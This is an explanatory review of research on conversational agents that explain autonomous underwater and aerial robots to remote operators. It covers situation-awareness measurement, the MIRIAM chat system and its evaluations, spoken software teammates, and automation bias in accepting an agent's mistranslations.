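# Conversational agents that explain autonomous robots and state their uncertainty to operators

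## What an operator needs to know about a remote robot

Remote autonomous robots work in places that people cannot easily reach or watch, such as the seabed, nuclear sites and offshore energy platforms. Onboard software chooses the robot's actions during a mission, while a human operator supervises from a distance and is responsible for the outcome. The operator follows the mission on a control interface, usually a map with status tables beside it. Some researchers have added a conversational agent to this interface. The agent is software that answers typed or spoken questions about the robot and may also send messages unprompted. These researchers study how well operators understand a robot they cannot see, and how an agent should explain the robot's behaviour when the agent is unsure of the reason.

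An underwater vehicle travelling to a survey area reports to its operator by sound, because radio fades quickly in seawater. The acoustic link is slow, carries little data and sometimes drops out. The operator sees a planned line on a map and a marker that moves only when a message gets through. If the marker leaves the line and the vehicle starts to climb, it may have a fault or be steering around an obstacle. It may also be surfacing to get its position from GPS before carrying on, a routine behaviour described in *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022). These cases look much the same on the map at first, and the operator has to decide whether to wait or abort the mission.

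### Situation awareness and how researchers measure it

This operator lacks situation awareness, which Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, defined in 1995 as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. "How deep is the vehicle now?" tests perception, "Is this climb part of the plan?" tests comprehension, and "Will it still reach the survey area before the battery runs low?" tests projection. An operator can do well on one level and badly on another, for example by knowing the vehicle's depth but not why it is changing.

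*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. All 14 referred to Endsley's levels, but the paper also reports criticisms of the definition, including that situation awareness is "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities" and that three separate levels oversimplify processes that run together.

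The best-tested way to measure situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which an experimenter runs a simulated mission and freezes it at a moment the operator cannot predict. The screens go blank, the operator answers questions about the situation at all three levels of awareness, and the mission resumes. The experimenter marks the answers against the simulator's record or the judgement of an expert who had full information. The questions need to cover the whole task, because an operator who learns that the experimenter always asks about the battery will pay more attention to it than usual.

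Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as current best practice. In one meta-analysis they draw on, it detected predicted differences between test conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that applied it as intended. These figures assume that the predictions, which came from theory, were correct. A rival method, which asks people questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible, detected predicted differences 64% of the time. There is much less evidence on whether SAGAT gives stable scores, and reviewers disagree on whether freezing the task disturbs performance. SAGAT also suits simulators far better than live missions.

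Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier, but most studies find no significant correlation between self-ratings and scores on questions asked during a freeze. One explanation in the literature is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload. This is a concern when testing a conversational agent, because fluent, reassuring messages could easily make operators feel better informed without improving their answers.

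The freeze technique may also underrate an agent. Some researchers hold that awareness belongs to the whole system of people, tools and displays rather than to one person. On that view, an operator who can get the battery level by typing a short question loses little by not remembering it, but a test with blank screens would still mark that operator wrong. The freeze score remains informative because memory matters when the link fails or events move fast. However, it measures what operators have taken in, and part of an agent's value may lie in what they can look up.

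### Mental models

Situation awareness concerns one mission at one moment. Operators also bring a mental model, a longer-lasting picture of the robot. *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) divides this model into a functional part (what the robot does) and a structural part (how it works), following the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird. An operator with some functional knowledge might know that the vehicle surfaces now and then. An operator with structural knowledge might know that it surfaces before a survey because a poor position estimate would spoil the data, and that its rules forbid surfacing on certain legs, and could therefore predict when it will next surface.

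Expectations guide what people look for on a display, and what they find there changes their expectations. Someone who believes that the vehicle never surfaces in transit will read a routine climb as a fault, however good the map is. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020) notes from earlier literature that mental models can also be incomplete, unstable or self-contradictory. They change over time, which makes them hard to track in an experiment. A single questionnaire at the end of a session measures the model only at that point and may miss how an explanation changed it during the session.

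### Four kinds of question

Operators ask for different things, and the answers need different information behind them.

A status report covers the robot's current task, position, battery level or remaining time. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) gives sample chats about an underwater vehicle, in which the operator asks what the vehicle is doing and learns that it is in transit, with about 15 minutes to go. An agent can answer such questions from the latest data alone.

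"Why" answers give a reason for something that happened. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a review of the field, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". If the operator asks why the vehicle is climbing, "because it has reached the start of the survey" explains how the climb came about, while "to improve the quality of the survey data" gives its purpose. Both answers can be true. According to the paper, "what for?" is more important for robots, but the right answer depends on what the person wanted to know.

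"Why not" answers explain why something the operator expected did not happen. In another of the sample chats, the operator asks why the vehicle is not taking a GPS fix, and the agent replies that it is not allowed to on this leg. The agent needs the rules that constrain the vehicle to give that answer, because a record of events covers only what happened. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami in which both "why" and "why not" explanations improved people's understanding of a system, but only "why" explanations raised their trust in it.

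"What if" questions concern situations that have not arisen, such as what the vehicle would do if it met an obstacle at its current position or if its battery drained faster than planned. To answer them, the agent needs a way to work out how the vehicle would behave under changed conditions. *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (2023) uses a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to predict another system's behaviour, and lets the user of a marine vehicle ask about alternative outcomes at any point.

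Most research on explaining robots has focused on "why" questions, but people may care more about other questions. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 online participants short videos and written accounts of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask. The largest category (21.4%) was about details of how the robot carried out the task. Participants rated questions about hypothetical situations and about how the robot makes sure it acts correctly as the most important to have answered, while "why" questions ranked second from last among 12 categories. Novices asked about simple facts, such as what the robot had done, more often than experienced people did.

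These people were imagining a robot in their home. An operator with a mission at risk, whose vehicle has just left its track, might well put "why" first. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that an agent that handles "why" well covers most of what its users need.

### An explanation has an audience

Facts that inform one person can confuse another. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), reports on a January 2019 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, about how software in machines such as cars, power grids and robots could explain its behaviour. One working group proposed a definition and used a car's navigation system as its main example.

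The system plans the fastest route home. The route leaves the freeway and rejoins it at the next opportunity because the system has received a traffic message about an accident on the stretch in between. From the car, there is no visible reason to take the slower road. An engineer could understand the detour from the log of traffic messages, but the average driver would need a symbol on the map or a line of text. The log, the symbol and the text all represent the relevant information in different ways.

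The group therefore defines a representation of some information, *E*, as an explanation of *X* for a target group *G*, such as drivers or engineers, if and only if processing *E* makes any representative member of *G* understand *X*. The word "representative" excludes unusual members, such as a driver who has never read a map. A system is explainable, for a given *X* and *G*, if the system itself, another program or a human expert can produce such an *E*.

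The group concedes that this definition only shifts the difficulty to defining "understand", and says computer scientists need help from psychology to do that. Under the definition, a message counts as an explanation only if operators understand it. Developers therefore must test a system with operators to establish that it is explainable, because inspecting its output themselves is not enough.

An operator needs a faithful explanation, one that names what actually caused the robot's behaviour. A driver who reads "accident ahead" will feel that a detour makes sense whether or not there was an accident. A definition that only requires an explanation to help people understand the behaviour would therefore allow a plausible invention, unless "understand" means "understand correctly".

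### Where the uncertainty comes from

An agent's answer is often uncertain, and what the operator should do depends on the source of the uncertainty.

Some uncertainty is about the robot's surroundings. For example, a sonar echo may come from a rock or a piece of equipment, and neither the vehicle's software nor anyone ashore can tell which, although a second look might resolve the question.

When reports arrive late, the operator can't be sure of the robot's current state. If the last message arrived several minutes ago, the position on the map is probably out of date. The robot's software has more recent readings, but the operator has to wait for the next message to see them.

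The explanation itself can also be uncertain. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019), writing about offshore robots, point out that when contact with an underwater vehicle is intermittent, there may be more than one possible account of what it is doing. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues give an example in *Explainable Autonomy*. An operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, and the agent offers two possible reasons, getting a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth, each with medium confidence. When the operator asks again later, the agent gives only the GPS fix, now with high confidence. The vehicle was presumably spiralling up for the same reason throughout, but more data had reached the agent by the time of the second answer.

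An operator who is told only "medium confidence" cannot tell which of these cases applies, or whether to wait for another message or send the vehicle back for a second look. It is also not obvious that the agent should mention doubtful reasons at all. Hastie and colleagues say that whether to give only what is certain or every option depends on the domain and on how much safety is at stake.

An agent built on a language model can also give a wrong answer without expressing any doubt. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a model without access to the robot's records may make up an answer that reads well but has nothing to do with what the robot did.

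An agent's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the agent is right, so about 70% of the statements it makes with 70% confidence are true. Nobody can check the calibration of a label such as "medium" until the designers specify the range of probabilities it covers.

Trust calibration means matching a person's reliance on a robot to the robot's actual reliability. This is difficult when a remote robot fails to complete its mission. Robb, Liu and Hastie studied this case in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, looking for explanations that would leave people with an appropriate amount of trust.

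An operator may rely on a robot too much or too little even when the agent's confidence is calibrated, for instance because the operator takes "medium" to mean "almost certain". A good explanation should lower trust in an unreliable robot, but researchers in this field often start from the finding that people trust remote robots less than robots in the same room, and so they tend to treat a rise in trust as a success.

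### The claims of the 2019 abstract

The volume that Greenyer and colleagues edited also contains a short abstract by Francisco Chiyah Garcia, David Robb and Helen Hastie of Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, who had worked on MIRIAM, a chat agent that runs beside the control display for underwater vehicles. They write that existing control interfaces are so complex that operators usually need training to read them. Natural language, they argue, is intuitive, and people already use conversational agents to ask about the weather or find a restaurant. They say that an agent running alongside the interface can increase the user's situation awareness and that users need little training to understand and use it.

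The abstract gives no figures for this. The claim rests on three papers that the same group published in 2018, and one of those, *Explain Yourself*, is a two-page system description that leaves evaluation with users to future work. The claims about awareness and training also need separate evidence. Comparing freeze scores with and without the agent would provide evidence about awareness. Showing that the agent takes little training would require testing it with people who had received little. The comparison with weather questions does not help much, because anyone can understand a weather forecast, whereas an operator has to know what a GPS fix is and which questions the agent can handle.

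The three authors claim less about uncertainty. They call it a challenging issue and say that finding the best way to handle it and present it to the user is essential for transparency. They also observe that autonomous systems work in changing surroundings and pursue changing goals, which designers cannot always know and program in advance. An agent that picks its answers from reasons somebody wrote before launch may therefore lack the true reason when the vehicle changes its own plan mid-mission because of something nobody foresaw. The agent may then give the operator the closest reason on its list.

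## MIRIAM: a chat window beside the control display for underwater vehicles

The Heriot-Watt group built MIRIAM with SeeByte, an Edinburgh company that makes software for uncrewed vehicles. SeeByte began as a spin-out of the university, according to the HUME project, a later research partnership between the two. *MIRIAM* (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2017) presented the first prototype, a chat window to the right of SeeByte's control interface. The name stands for Multimodal Intelligent Interaction for Autonomous Systems, and the system is "multimodal" because it gives the operator both pictures and text.

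SeeTrack, SeeByte's commercial control interface, shows a vehicle's track on a map, with status tables alongside. The trade magazine Marine Technology Reporter (2016) reported that more than 20 navies had chosen it. The vehicles run Neptune, SeeByte's autonomy software. To plan a mission, the operator sets objectives instead of a fixed route. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes two kinds of objective: surveying an area in a search pattern, and revisiting an item, such as a suspected unexploded mine, for a closer look. Neptune works out a provisional track for each vehicle and draws it on the map. The operator accepts the tracks or moves objectives between vehicles, then uploads the plan and releases the vehicles.

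From then on, the line on the map shows only a vehicle's expected track, which the vehicle may leave for good reasons. The current may change, or a sensor may detect a new object, which Neptune adds to the objectives. Vehicles can also swap tasks or take over the work of one that has failed, according to SeeByte's *Neptune* page.

### One question, from the vehicle to the reply

MIRIAM collects the data it needs to answer questions such as "What is the battery level of vehicle0?" before the operator asks them. It repeatedly retrieves the latest vehicle data from Neptune and stores it in a database, together with the mission plan and text reports from REGIME, an older Heriot-Watt program. Because the database keeps past events as well as current readings, the operator can also ask what the vehicle did earlier.

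The question then goes to a rule-based parser, which matches the typed words against keywords and patterns and turns them into a formal request, in this case for the battery level of vehicle0. The request passes to an interaction manager, also rule-based, which selects whether to supply information, ask the operator to clarify or offer help. Here it fetches the latest battery reading from the database and passes it to the last component, a text generator, which inserts the number into a ready-made sentence: "The battery level is 62 percent."

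The developers of MIRIAM's parser cannot list the names of vehicles and survey areas in advance, because the people who plan each mission choose them. MIRIAM therefore takes the names from the mission plan. If the plan contains a vehicle called "auv1", the parser recognises "auv1" in a question without any change to its code.

Operators also leave words out when they type. After asking about vehicle0's battery level, an operator may type "What about vehicle1?", and the parser takes the missing words from the previous question. It handles pronouns in a similar way, so after "Where is Vehicle0?" an operator can ask for "its" estimated time to completion.

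MIRIAM also sends messages without being asked. In a sample conversation from Robb and colleagues, it reports that the vehicle is heading to the survey area, then that it has arrived, and later that the battery has fallen below 50%. It ranks events by importance and pins critical warnings, such as fault messages, so that they stay in view as the conversation scrolls. The operator can also set reminders, for example to ask the maintenance crew to check the battery.

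The first versions reported facts about the mission: position, objectives, progress, faults and the time left until recovery. The team later added answers to "why" questions, drawn from an expert's model of the vehicle's behaviour. The status replies in the published examples express no uncertainty. Each message shows when MIRIAM sent it, but not the age of the reading behind a figure such as "62 percent", which could be several minutes old over a slow acoustic link. An operator would have to check elsewhere whether the figure was current.

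### Why the wording is fixed, and an earlier system that did otherwise

The research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence partly funded MIRIAM. Robb and colleagues explain that they used rules because their funders required uniform wording that follows standard operating procedures. They don't say why this matters, but probably it helps operators learn what each message means, since a low battery, for example, always produces the same sentence. Developers can also read all the templates before a mission, and any number in a reply comes from the database. The drawback is that a sensible question fails if its wording fits none of the patterns. For future work, the team suggested combining rules with machine learning so the system could handle a wider range of situations.

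The closest predecessor was WITAS, a spoken dialogue system for a simulated robot helicopter. Lemon, Bracy and colleagues (2001) introduced it in *The WITAS multi-modal dialogue system I*. The operator could give orders as well as ask questions. In one demonstration, the operator tells the helicopter to look for a red car, sends it to a point on the map, then redirects it to a tower. When the helicopter finds a red car, it asks whether this is the right one.

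The dialogue software and the helicopter's planner shared one record of current and planned tasks, which Lemon, Gruenstein and colleagues call an activity tree in *Multi-tasking and Collaborative Activities in Dialogue Systems*. When a task's status changed, the system added the change to a list of things it might report, then filtered out anything irrelevant or repetitive, but never warnings. Lemon and colleagues argue that templates are too inflexible for a robot with several tasks under way. WITAS composed its sentences from a grammar and reused the operator's names for things. It interpreted the operator's speech with the same grammar, so an operator who copied the system's phrasing could expect it to understand.

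Robb and colleagues regard WITAS as tied to one system and designed mainly for control. Control suits an aircraft with a good radio link, but an underwater vehicle has to manage by itself for long stretches, so they designed MIRIAM to keep the operator informed. They also designed it to work with any vehicle that runs Neptune. WITAS had been tested in a controlled experiment with 20 beginners, which bears directly on how much training an operator needs, but Robb and colleagues mistakenly write that nobody evaluated it with human subjects.

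### The 2018 study

Robb and colleagues tested MIRIAM on 16 people (14 men and 2 women) from the company that makes SeeTrack. All had worked on developing the display, in roles such as software engineer. The team chose experts because beginners, unfamiliar with the map and tables, would probably turn to the chat for that reason alone. Testing beginners would therefore show little about whether chat improves the display for people who can already use it. But experts are scarce, and the researchers worried that splitting so few people into groups would leave too little statistical power. So everyone did the same task with the same combined interface, and the researchers looked for correlations.

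Participants read a short tutorial sheet about the task and the kinds of information the chat could supply. They then followed a simulated single-vehicle mission, run at eight times normal speed to make it harder to keep up and to save time. The team showed a video recording of SeeTrack beside a live chat window so that everyone saw the same mission, and limited the chat's database to events up to the current moment in the video.

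The experimenter paused the mission at eight set points and read out a question each time. Some questions were about facts such as the vehicle's location or current objective, others about mission timing, and others about what would happen next, for example whether the battery would last until the recovery point. The measure of situation awareness was the percentage of correct answers, and "don't know" counted as wrong. After each answer, the participant said whether it had come from the chat, from SeeTrack or from both.

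The mean score was 85.2%, with scores ranging from 62.5% to 100%. Participants used the chat for a median of six answers and SeeTrack for a median of four (an answer that used both counted towards each). The difference was statistically significant, and it surprised the researchers because the participants had helped to make SeeTrack's map and tables.

People who showed a stronger preference for diagrams and spatial relations on a standard thinking-style questionnaire used the chat less and scored lower on the questions. Robb and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the influence of that preference. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and −1 means that one falls perfectly as the other rises. The partial correlation was 0.72 between chat use and awareness, and −0.58 between SeeTrack use and awareness.

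MIRIAM answered 86.4% of queries appropriately, excluding misspelt questions and questions on subjects it did not cover. Including the misspelt questions lowered the figure to 84.0%, and adding those on uncovered subjects lowered it to 78.8%. Results varied widely between participants. One got an appropriate response to every query, while another got one to only 58%.

Participants gave the combined interface a mean usability score of about 76 out of 100 (75.6 in the results table, 76.6 in the text). They were less positive about the chat itself, giving it a mean satisfaction score of 3.0 out of 5. In their comments, eight of the 16 participants praised how easily or quickly they could get information, five liked the notifications, and one valued being able to use the chat to confirm what the map seemed to show.

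Participants complained about both the information MIRIAM had and how it reported it. The mission data lacked the vehicle's spiral descent to its survey depth, a manoeuvre an operator might ask about. One participant said "it can be hard to think of a different way to phrase a question" once the first attempt had failed. Another received a warning of a general electric fault, asked what that was and got no explanation. Two said there was sometimes too much information, although one of them suspected that the speeded-up mission made the updates seem more frequent than they would be at sea. Participants also asked for a sound with critical alarms and for positions in the chat to link to the map. The team added speech, definitions of terms and explanations of behaviour to later versions.

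### Did the chat raise awareness?

Robb and colleagues say their study provides evidence that adding a conversational agent can improve awareness "over a system that uses graphics alone". But no group in the study used graphics alone, so we don't know how these 16 people would have scored on the same questions with only SeeTrack. As its developers, they might well have done about as well. The team did not form two groups because experts were scarce, but each person could have followed one mission with the chat and a similar one without it.

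The correlation could have other explanations. Attentive participants may have both asked more questions and remembered more. Participants who found the chat frustrating may have given up on it and been flustered for the rest of the task. The sample was also only 16 people, so a standard approximation puts the plausible range for the correlation of 0.72 at roughly 0.3 to 0.9. All the scores were between five and eight correct answers out of eight, so a single answer could change a participant's rank considerably.

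The way the team counted sources narrows the finding further. If participants named a source for all eight answers, the chat count is eight minus the number of answers that came from SeeTrack alone. The positive correlation then means that people who relied on SeeTrack alone for more answers tended to get more answers wrong. The negative correlation for SeeTrack use comes largely from the same counts, so it adds little independent support.

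The set-up may have made it harder to answer correctly from SeeTrack alone. The map and tables were a video, so participants presumably could not zoom in or open another panel, as they could at work, while the chat responded to whatever they typed. One example question asked for the total mission progress, which MIRIAM could give directly. Anyone using the video, which played at eight times normal speed, had to find the number on the screen before the mission moved on. Robb and colleagues do not report which questions people got wrong or which source they had used for those answers, and that breakdown would help to separate these possibilities.

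The established freeze test blanks the screens so that participants cannot look things up during the pause. Robb and colleagues say they paused the mission "in a similar manner" but do not mention blanking any screens. Several details suggest that participants could consult the interface after hearing a question. Robb and colleagues describe people using the chat "when asked for information", they measured how long each answer took, and they asked in the satisfaction questionnaire whether it was easy to get the information needed to answer.

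If so, the 85.2% partly measures how well operators find information, and it is weaker evidence that they keep a better picture of the mission. That would also explain the high chat count, since asking in the chat may be the quickest way to answer a question.

The findings are still useful to a designer because people who knew the display well chose to use a chat window that was new to them, and most found the combination easy to use. Robb and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may have been due to novelty, and they planned long-term studies to find out.

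### Little training, but for whom?

The 2018 paper claims in its introduction, before any results, that operators need little training. The MIRIAM project's *About MIRIAM* page makes the stronger claim that natural language requires no memorised commands and no "traditional training". The study shows that a short tutorial sheet was enough for SeeTrack's own developers, but they already knew what the vehicle could do, what its objectives meant and what sort of data the mission produced, all of which a new operator has to learn. SeeByte offers customers on-site theoretical and practical training in all its products, according to its *SeeTrack* page.

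Several participants thought that the chat would help less experienced operators. One said it gave access to information that only an expert could easily find in SeeTrack. These experts may be right, but the study included no less experienced operators. Even the experts asked about subjects that MIRIAM did not cover. Beginners would know less about its limits and would probably ask about such subjects more often.

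In an experiment with WITAS, described in *Targeted Help for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Hockey, Lemon and colleagues recruited 20 people at Stanford University who had never used a spoken dialogue system. After minimal written instructions, the participants had to direct the simulated helicopter through five tasks, such as finding a red car and then landing. When the system failed to understand a sentence, one group saw only the words "not recognized". The other group heard what the system had picked up, what the problem was and a similar sentence that would work. For example, someone who asked the helicopter to "fly over to the hospital" might learn that the system accepted "fly to the hospital".

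On the first task, 45% of the people without this help gave up, compared with 11% of those who had it. By the fifth task, everyone in the helped group reported finishing, as did 80% of the others. Under the strictest standard, which required a transcript showing that the person had met every goal, the figures for that task were 89% and 40%. The groups were small, and misheard speech caused some failures that typing would avoid. Giving orders is also harder than asking for a battery level. Even so, these beginners could speak in ordinary English but still had to learn which phrasings the system accepted.

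MIRIAM could have borrowed Hockey and colleagues' remedy for parser failures, which is to suggest a rewording. MIRIAM's users could type "help", but when the parser failed, the participant who could not think of another way to phrase a question had to find one unaided. Operators learn a little about the system from each suggestion, and suggestions are compatible with fixed templates.

### A first trial at sea, and a stronger claim

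After the study, the team connected MIRIAM to a real vehicle for the first time. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications for Improved Command* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) reports six days of trials over about six weeks in a Scottish sea loch. An IVER-3, a torpedo-shaped vehicle 2.1 metres long, surveyed a small area of seabed. Its acoustic modem could reach at most 3.5 kilometres, and the operator on shore had none, so a small uncrewed surface boat called a Sonobot received the vehicle's messages by sound and passed them on over WiFi. By the end, the operator could follow the mission on SeeTrack and question MIRIAM about it from the control room.

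The trial exposed problems that had not appeared in simulation. Simulated vehicles were always reachable over WiFi, but the part of MIRIAM that detects vehicles was not ready for a real one that drops in and out of contact. The real vehicle also sent its messages in a slightly different format, which affected its GPS location, although MIRIAM still relayed the mission plan and objectives correctly. The vehicle's location is among the first things an operator wants to know, and a study based on simulated data could not have shown that MIRIAM's answer might be unreliable at sea. During the trials MIRIAM handled only questions, so the operator had to use SeeTrack to start or abort a mission.

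This was a test of the engineering. The paper reports no awareness scores, no comparison with SeeTrack alone and no group of operators. But its introduction states that adding MIRIAM to the display "has already been shown to improve situation awareness" for experienced operators, and cites the study of the 16 developers. A few pages later it says only that MIRIAM is "associated with" improved awareness, which is what the study found.

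The stronger reading persisted in a 2019 position paper on offshore robots, where Hastie and colleagues write that one study "showed" that MIRIAM, alongside a graphical display, can improve operators' awareness. The study they cite is again the one with the 16 developers. A reader who starts with the position paper would reasonably assume that someone had compared operators with and without the agent.

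Turner's trade-press article *A question of trust*, based on an interview with Helen Hastie, describes a trial with real underwater vehicles at Loch Linnhe, on Scotland's west coast, and says the trial increased awareness and trust and made training easier. This appears to be Robb and colleagues' trial, since they thank the Underwater Centre in Fort William, which is on that loch. If so, the article claims three benefits that nobody measured in the trial.

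### What became of MIRIAM

Later work, under the ORCA Hub, moved from the seabed to offshore platforms. The hub was a publicly funded consortium of five British universities, led by those in Edinburgh, that developed robots to inspect and repair energy installations. The operator would supervise a mixed team of walking, wheeled and flying robots instead of one vehicle on a survey. The Heriot-Watt group sketched a group chat in which the operator could write to each robot by name. They also tried using a Furhat to speak for the whole team. A Furhat is a robot head with a projected face that talks, blinks and turns towards the listener.

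In *Towards a Conversational Agent for Remote Robot-Human Teaming*, Lopes, Robb and colleagues describe how they collected conversations with the Furhat. They gave 25 students three minutes to put out a fire on an imaginary oil rig by talking to the robot. The students thought they were speaking to an automatic assistant, but a hidden experimenter chose its replies, mostly from prepared sentences. The researchers collected the data to guide the design of a future system, so the sessions did not test MIRIAM's software.

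Each student did the task twice. In one version the Furhat proposed which robots to send and the student agreed, and in the other the student decided. The researchers measured trust with a 14-item questionnaire and found no significant difference between the two versions. They then compared the students by which version came first. Those who had started with the Furhat in charge expected it to make errors less often (a median of 10% of the time, against 20% for the others). Hastie and colleagues conclude that handing over control at first leads to higher trust overall, but the significant result concerns one item of the questionnaire, in a comparison they made after the main one had shown no significant difference. They did not measure awareness.

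Turner describes a later version of MIRIAM, developed with the French oil company Total, that works through a digital twin, a detailed computer replica of a platform. An operator could ask the robot where it was going and why, or tell it to send back a picture of a valve. At the time of the article, the plan was to start with a tracked robot on routine inspections at Total's Shetland Gas Plant.

The published work on MIRIAM covers demonstrations, the single session with 16 developers, the trials in the loch and the plans for Shetland, but includes no results from operators who used it over weeks or months. The long-term studies that Robb and colleagues had planned do not appear in the later papers on the sea trials and the Furhat. SeeByte still sells SeeTrack and Neptune, and their product pages list no chat agent. SeeByte's *Vehicle Interoperability* case study describes a joint mission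 that British, Dutch and US naval teams ran with four vehicles during a 2024 exercise in Portugal. The company credits SeeTrack, Neptune and the US Navy's own control software.

In a later project for the UK Ministry of Defence, SeeByte continued to work on the problem that MIRIAM addressed. It set out to adjust the number and content of the messages operators receive, which was one of the complaints in 2018. The planned software would also predict what a vehicle is doing between updates, then flag where its actual behaviour had differed.

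## Two further tests: a talking aircraft teammate and an agent that misread reports

Everyone in the MIRIAM study worked with the chat window, so the study could not show what the chat added. *Can we talk?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of messages by having each person work with a software teammate that was silent in one trial and sent messages in two others.

### Silence, text and voice

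Bogg and colleagues were interested in future drone traffic systems, where software will make most decisions and the human supervisor may lose track of what it is doing. They tested a simplified version. On a display like an air traffic radar, coloured squares drift from the edge towards the centre, at most five at a time. The participant must get each square cleared before it crosses a line near the centre or hits another square. Small squares earn the most points, and large ones carry the heaviest penalties.

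The 24 participants were staff and students at Coventry University with no experience of air traffic control. After 15 minutes of training and practice, each did three ten-minute trials in varying order. The teammate was silent in one trial and gave short messages about once a minute in the other two, as text in one and speech in the other. Each text message stayed on the screen for as long as it would have taken to say aloud. The design could therefore separate the benefit of the information from the benefit of hearing it. The paper calls this a conversational interface, but participants could only read or listen and could not ask the teammate questions.

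Participants cleared an average of 13.74 squares a minute when the teammate spoke, compared with 13.25 when it was silent. This is a small effect, about five extra squares per trial or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants' points did not rise significantly. The results for text fell between the other two, and the significant overall differences were between voice and silence. This weakly supports the paper's conclusion that speech itself helped, beyond the information in the messages.

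Even the small effect is less certain than its p-value of 0.022 suggests. Bogg and colleagues divided each trial into ten one-minute samples and analysed 240 cases per condition, but these came from only 24 people, and samples from the same person tend to be similar. The researchers acknowledge that extra samples do not make up for a shortage of participants, and they describe the study as a pilot.

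The effect also varied with how much of the work the teammate did. Six people did everything themselves, six chose squares for the teammate to clear, six picked from options it generated, and six supervised while it did the whole job. Text helped most in the group that chose squares for the teammate, where people cleared 14.48 squares a minute instead of 13.37. Messages made no significant difference to the supervisors, who mostly left the teammate alone.

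To measure awareness, the researchers froze each trial three times and asked participants about things such as the squares' colour, speed and likely collisions. Participants left 70% of the questions unanswered and got 28% of the rest right, for an average score of about 8%. Overall scores did not differ significantly between silence, text and voice, but scores this low leave little room for a difference to appear. Bogg and colleagues therefore do not consider the effect on awareness to have been reliably tested.

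They nevertheless argue that better performance is indirect evidence of better awareness, because good awareness should lead to good performance. This assumes the link they had failed to find. Someone can clear a square near the line because of a warning and still learn nothing about the other four.

Self-rated workload did not change significantly either. The voice had a much larger effect on people's attitude to the software. Their ratings of it as a teammate were 14.6 with silence, 14.2 with text and 19.0 with the voice, which was more than one standard deviation above silence. Twenty of the 24 people said they preferred the voice.

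### Spoken advice

The people who picked from the teammate's options also received advice on strategy. When all the squares were well clear of the line, the teammate sometimes recommended putting points ahead of safety. Participants followed 53% of these riskier suggestions when they read them and 75% when they heard them. With six people in the group, one or two could account for much of the gap. The advice may also have been sensible, so following it was not necessarily a mistake, but an operator's readiness to act on a message should not depend on whether it is spoken or written.

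Bogg (2022) continued the work with two more experiments in *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface*. In one, when participants gave the teammate instructions aloud instead of silently, they scored higher on freeze questions about their most recent square (38% compared with 22%) but cleared fewer squares.

The other experiment used a more realistic task. Thirty-six people, working from home during the pandemic, watched simulated drones over the English Midlands. When a drone was about to enter restricted airspace, they could contact it, send another drone to intercept it or mark a warning zone around it. One version of the agent displayed its recommendations silently, a second also spoke them in short sentences, and a third spoke both the recommendations and the reasons for them. Participants followed 75% of the silent recommendations and 85% of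 the spoken ones, with or without reasons. Freeze scores again showed no significant difference. This time people recalled about five items at each freeze, so very low scores are less likely to explain the lack of a difference.

Bogg concludes that spoken reasons kept people from trusting the agent too much. Bogg tested this in the last three minutes of each participant's final trial, when half of the agent's recommendations were wrong. But the agent first announced that its speed calculations had failed and suggested reviewing each recommendation carefully, and only four incidents followed. People may not check an agent's wrong answers without such a warning.

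### A room called "solver"

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, which can lead people to favour its output even when other information contradicts it. In *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface*, Zaroukian, Bakdash and colleagues (2017) looked for this bias in people who had to check whether an agent had understood them.

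Their 161 participants walked around a building, read posters and reported the answers to 36 questions, such as which character eats pineapples. They typed their reports into a phone in ordinary English. The agent translated each report into a restricted form of English that a computer can also process, and the participant accepted or rejected the translation. Accepted reports went into a database, and a question on the dashboard turned green once the database held enough information to answer it. Each team aimed to turn every question green.

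The researchers counted about 92% of the agent's translations as correct. They had given it every name and relation the task required, so they marked a translation wrong if it contained a word or phrase outside that vocabulary. This method would miss a wrong translation that used only the supplied vocabulary, so the agent's true accuracy may have been lower.

Participants accepted 105 of the 184 wrong translations (57%). In teams whose phones shared a database throughout, they accepted 77 of 119 (65%). In teams whose phones stayed offline until the end, so that each person saw only their own reports, they accepted 28 of 65 (43%). Offline participants therefore rejected 57% of the wrong translations, compared with 35% for connected participants. The odds of rejection were more than twice as high offline, as Zaroukian and colleagues correctly state on their conference poster, but the paper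 incorrectly says that offline participants were more than twice as likely to reject a wrong translation.

The published counts also show that participants still did some checking. They rejected 43% of the wrong translations but less than 4% of the others. Errors made up 7.4% of the translations the agent offered and 4.5% of those participants accepted. The confirmation step was meant to stop errors, but more than half of them got through.

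One of the paper's examples shows how an error can enter the database and spread:

1. A participant types "Zebra is in the solver room", meaning the silver room. The agent has no such room in its vocabulary, so it offers to record that there is a room named "solver".
2. Most of the agent's earlier translations were correct, so the participant has got used to accepting them. They read this one less carefully and accept it too.
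3. The database now contains a room that does not exist. When someone reports that an apple is in the solver room, the agent finds a match and produces a tidy sentence that places the apple there. This error is harder to spot, because the sentence no longer mentions a new room.
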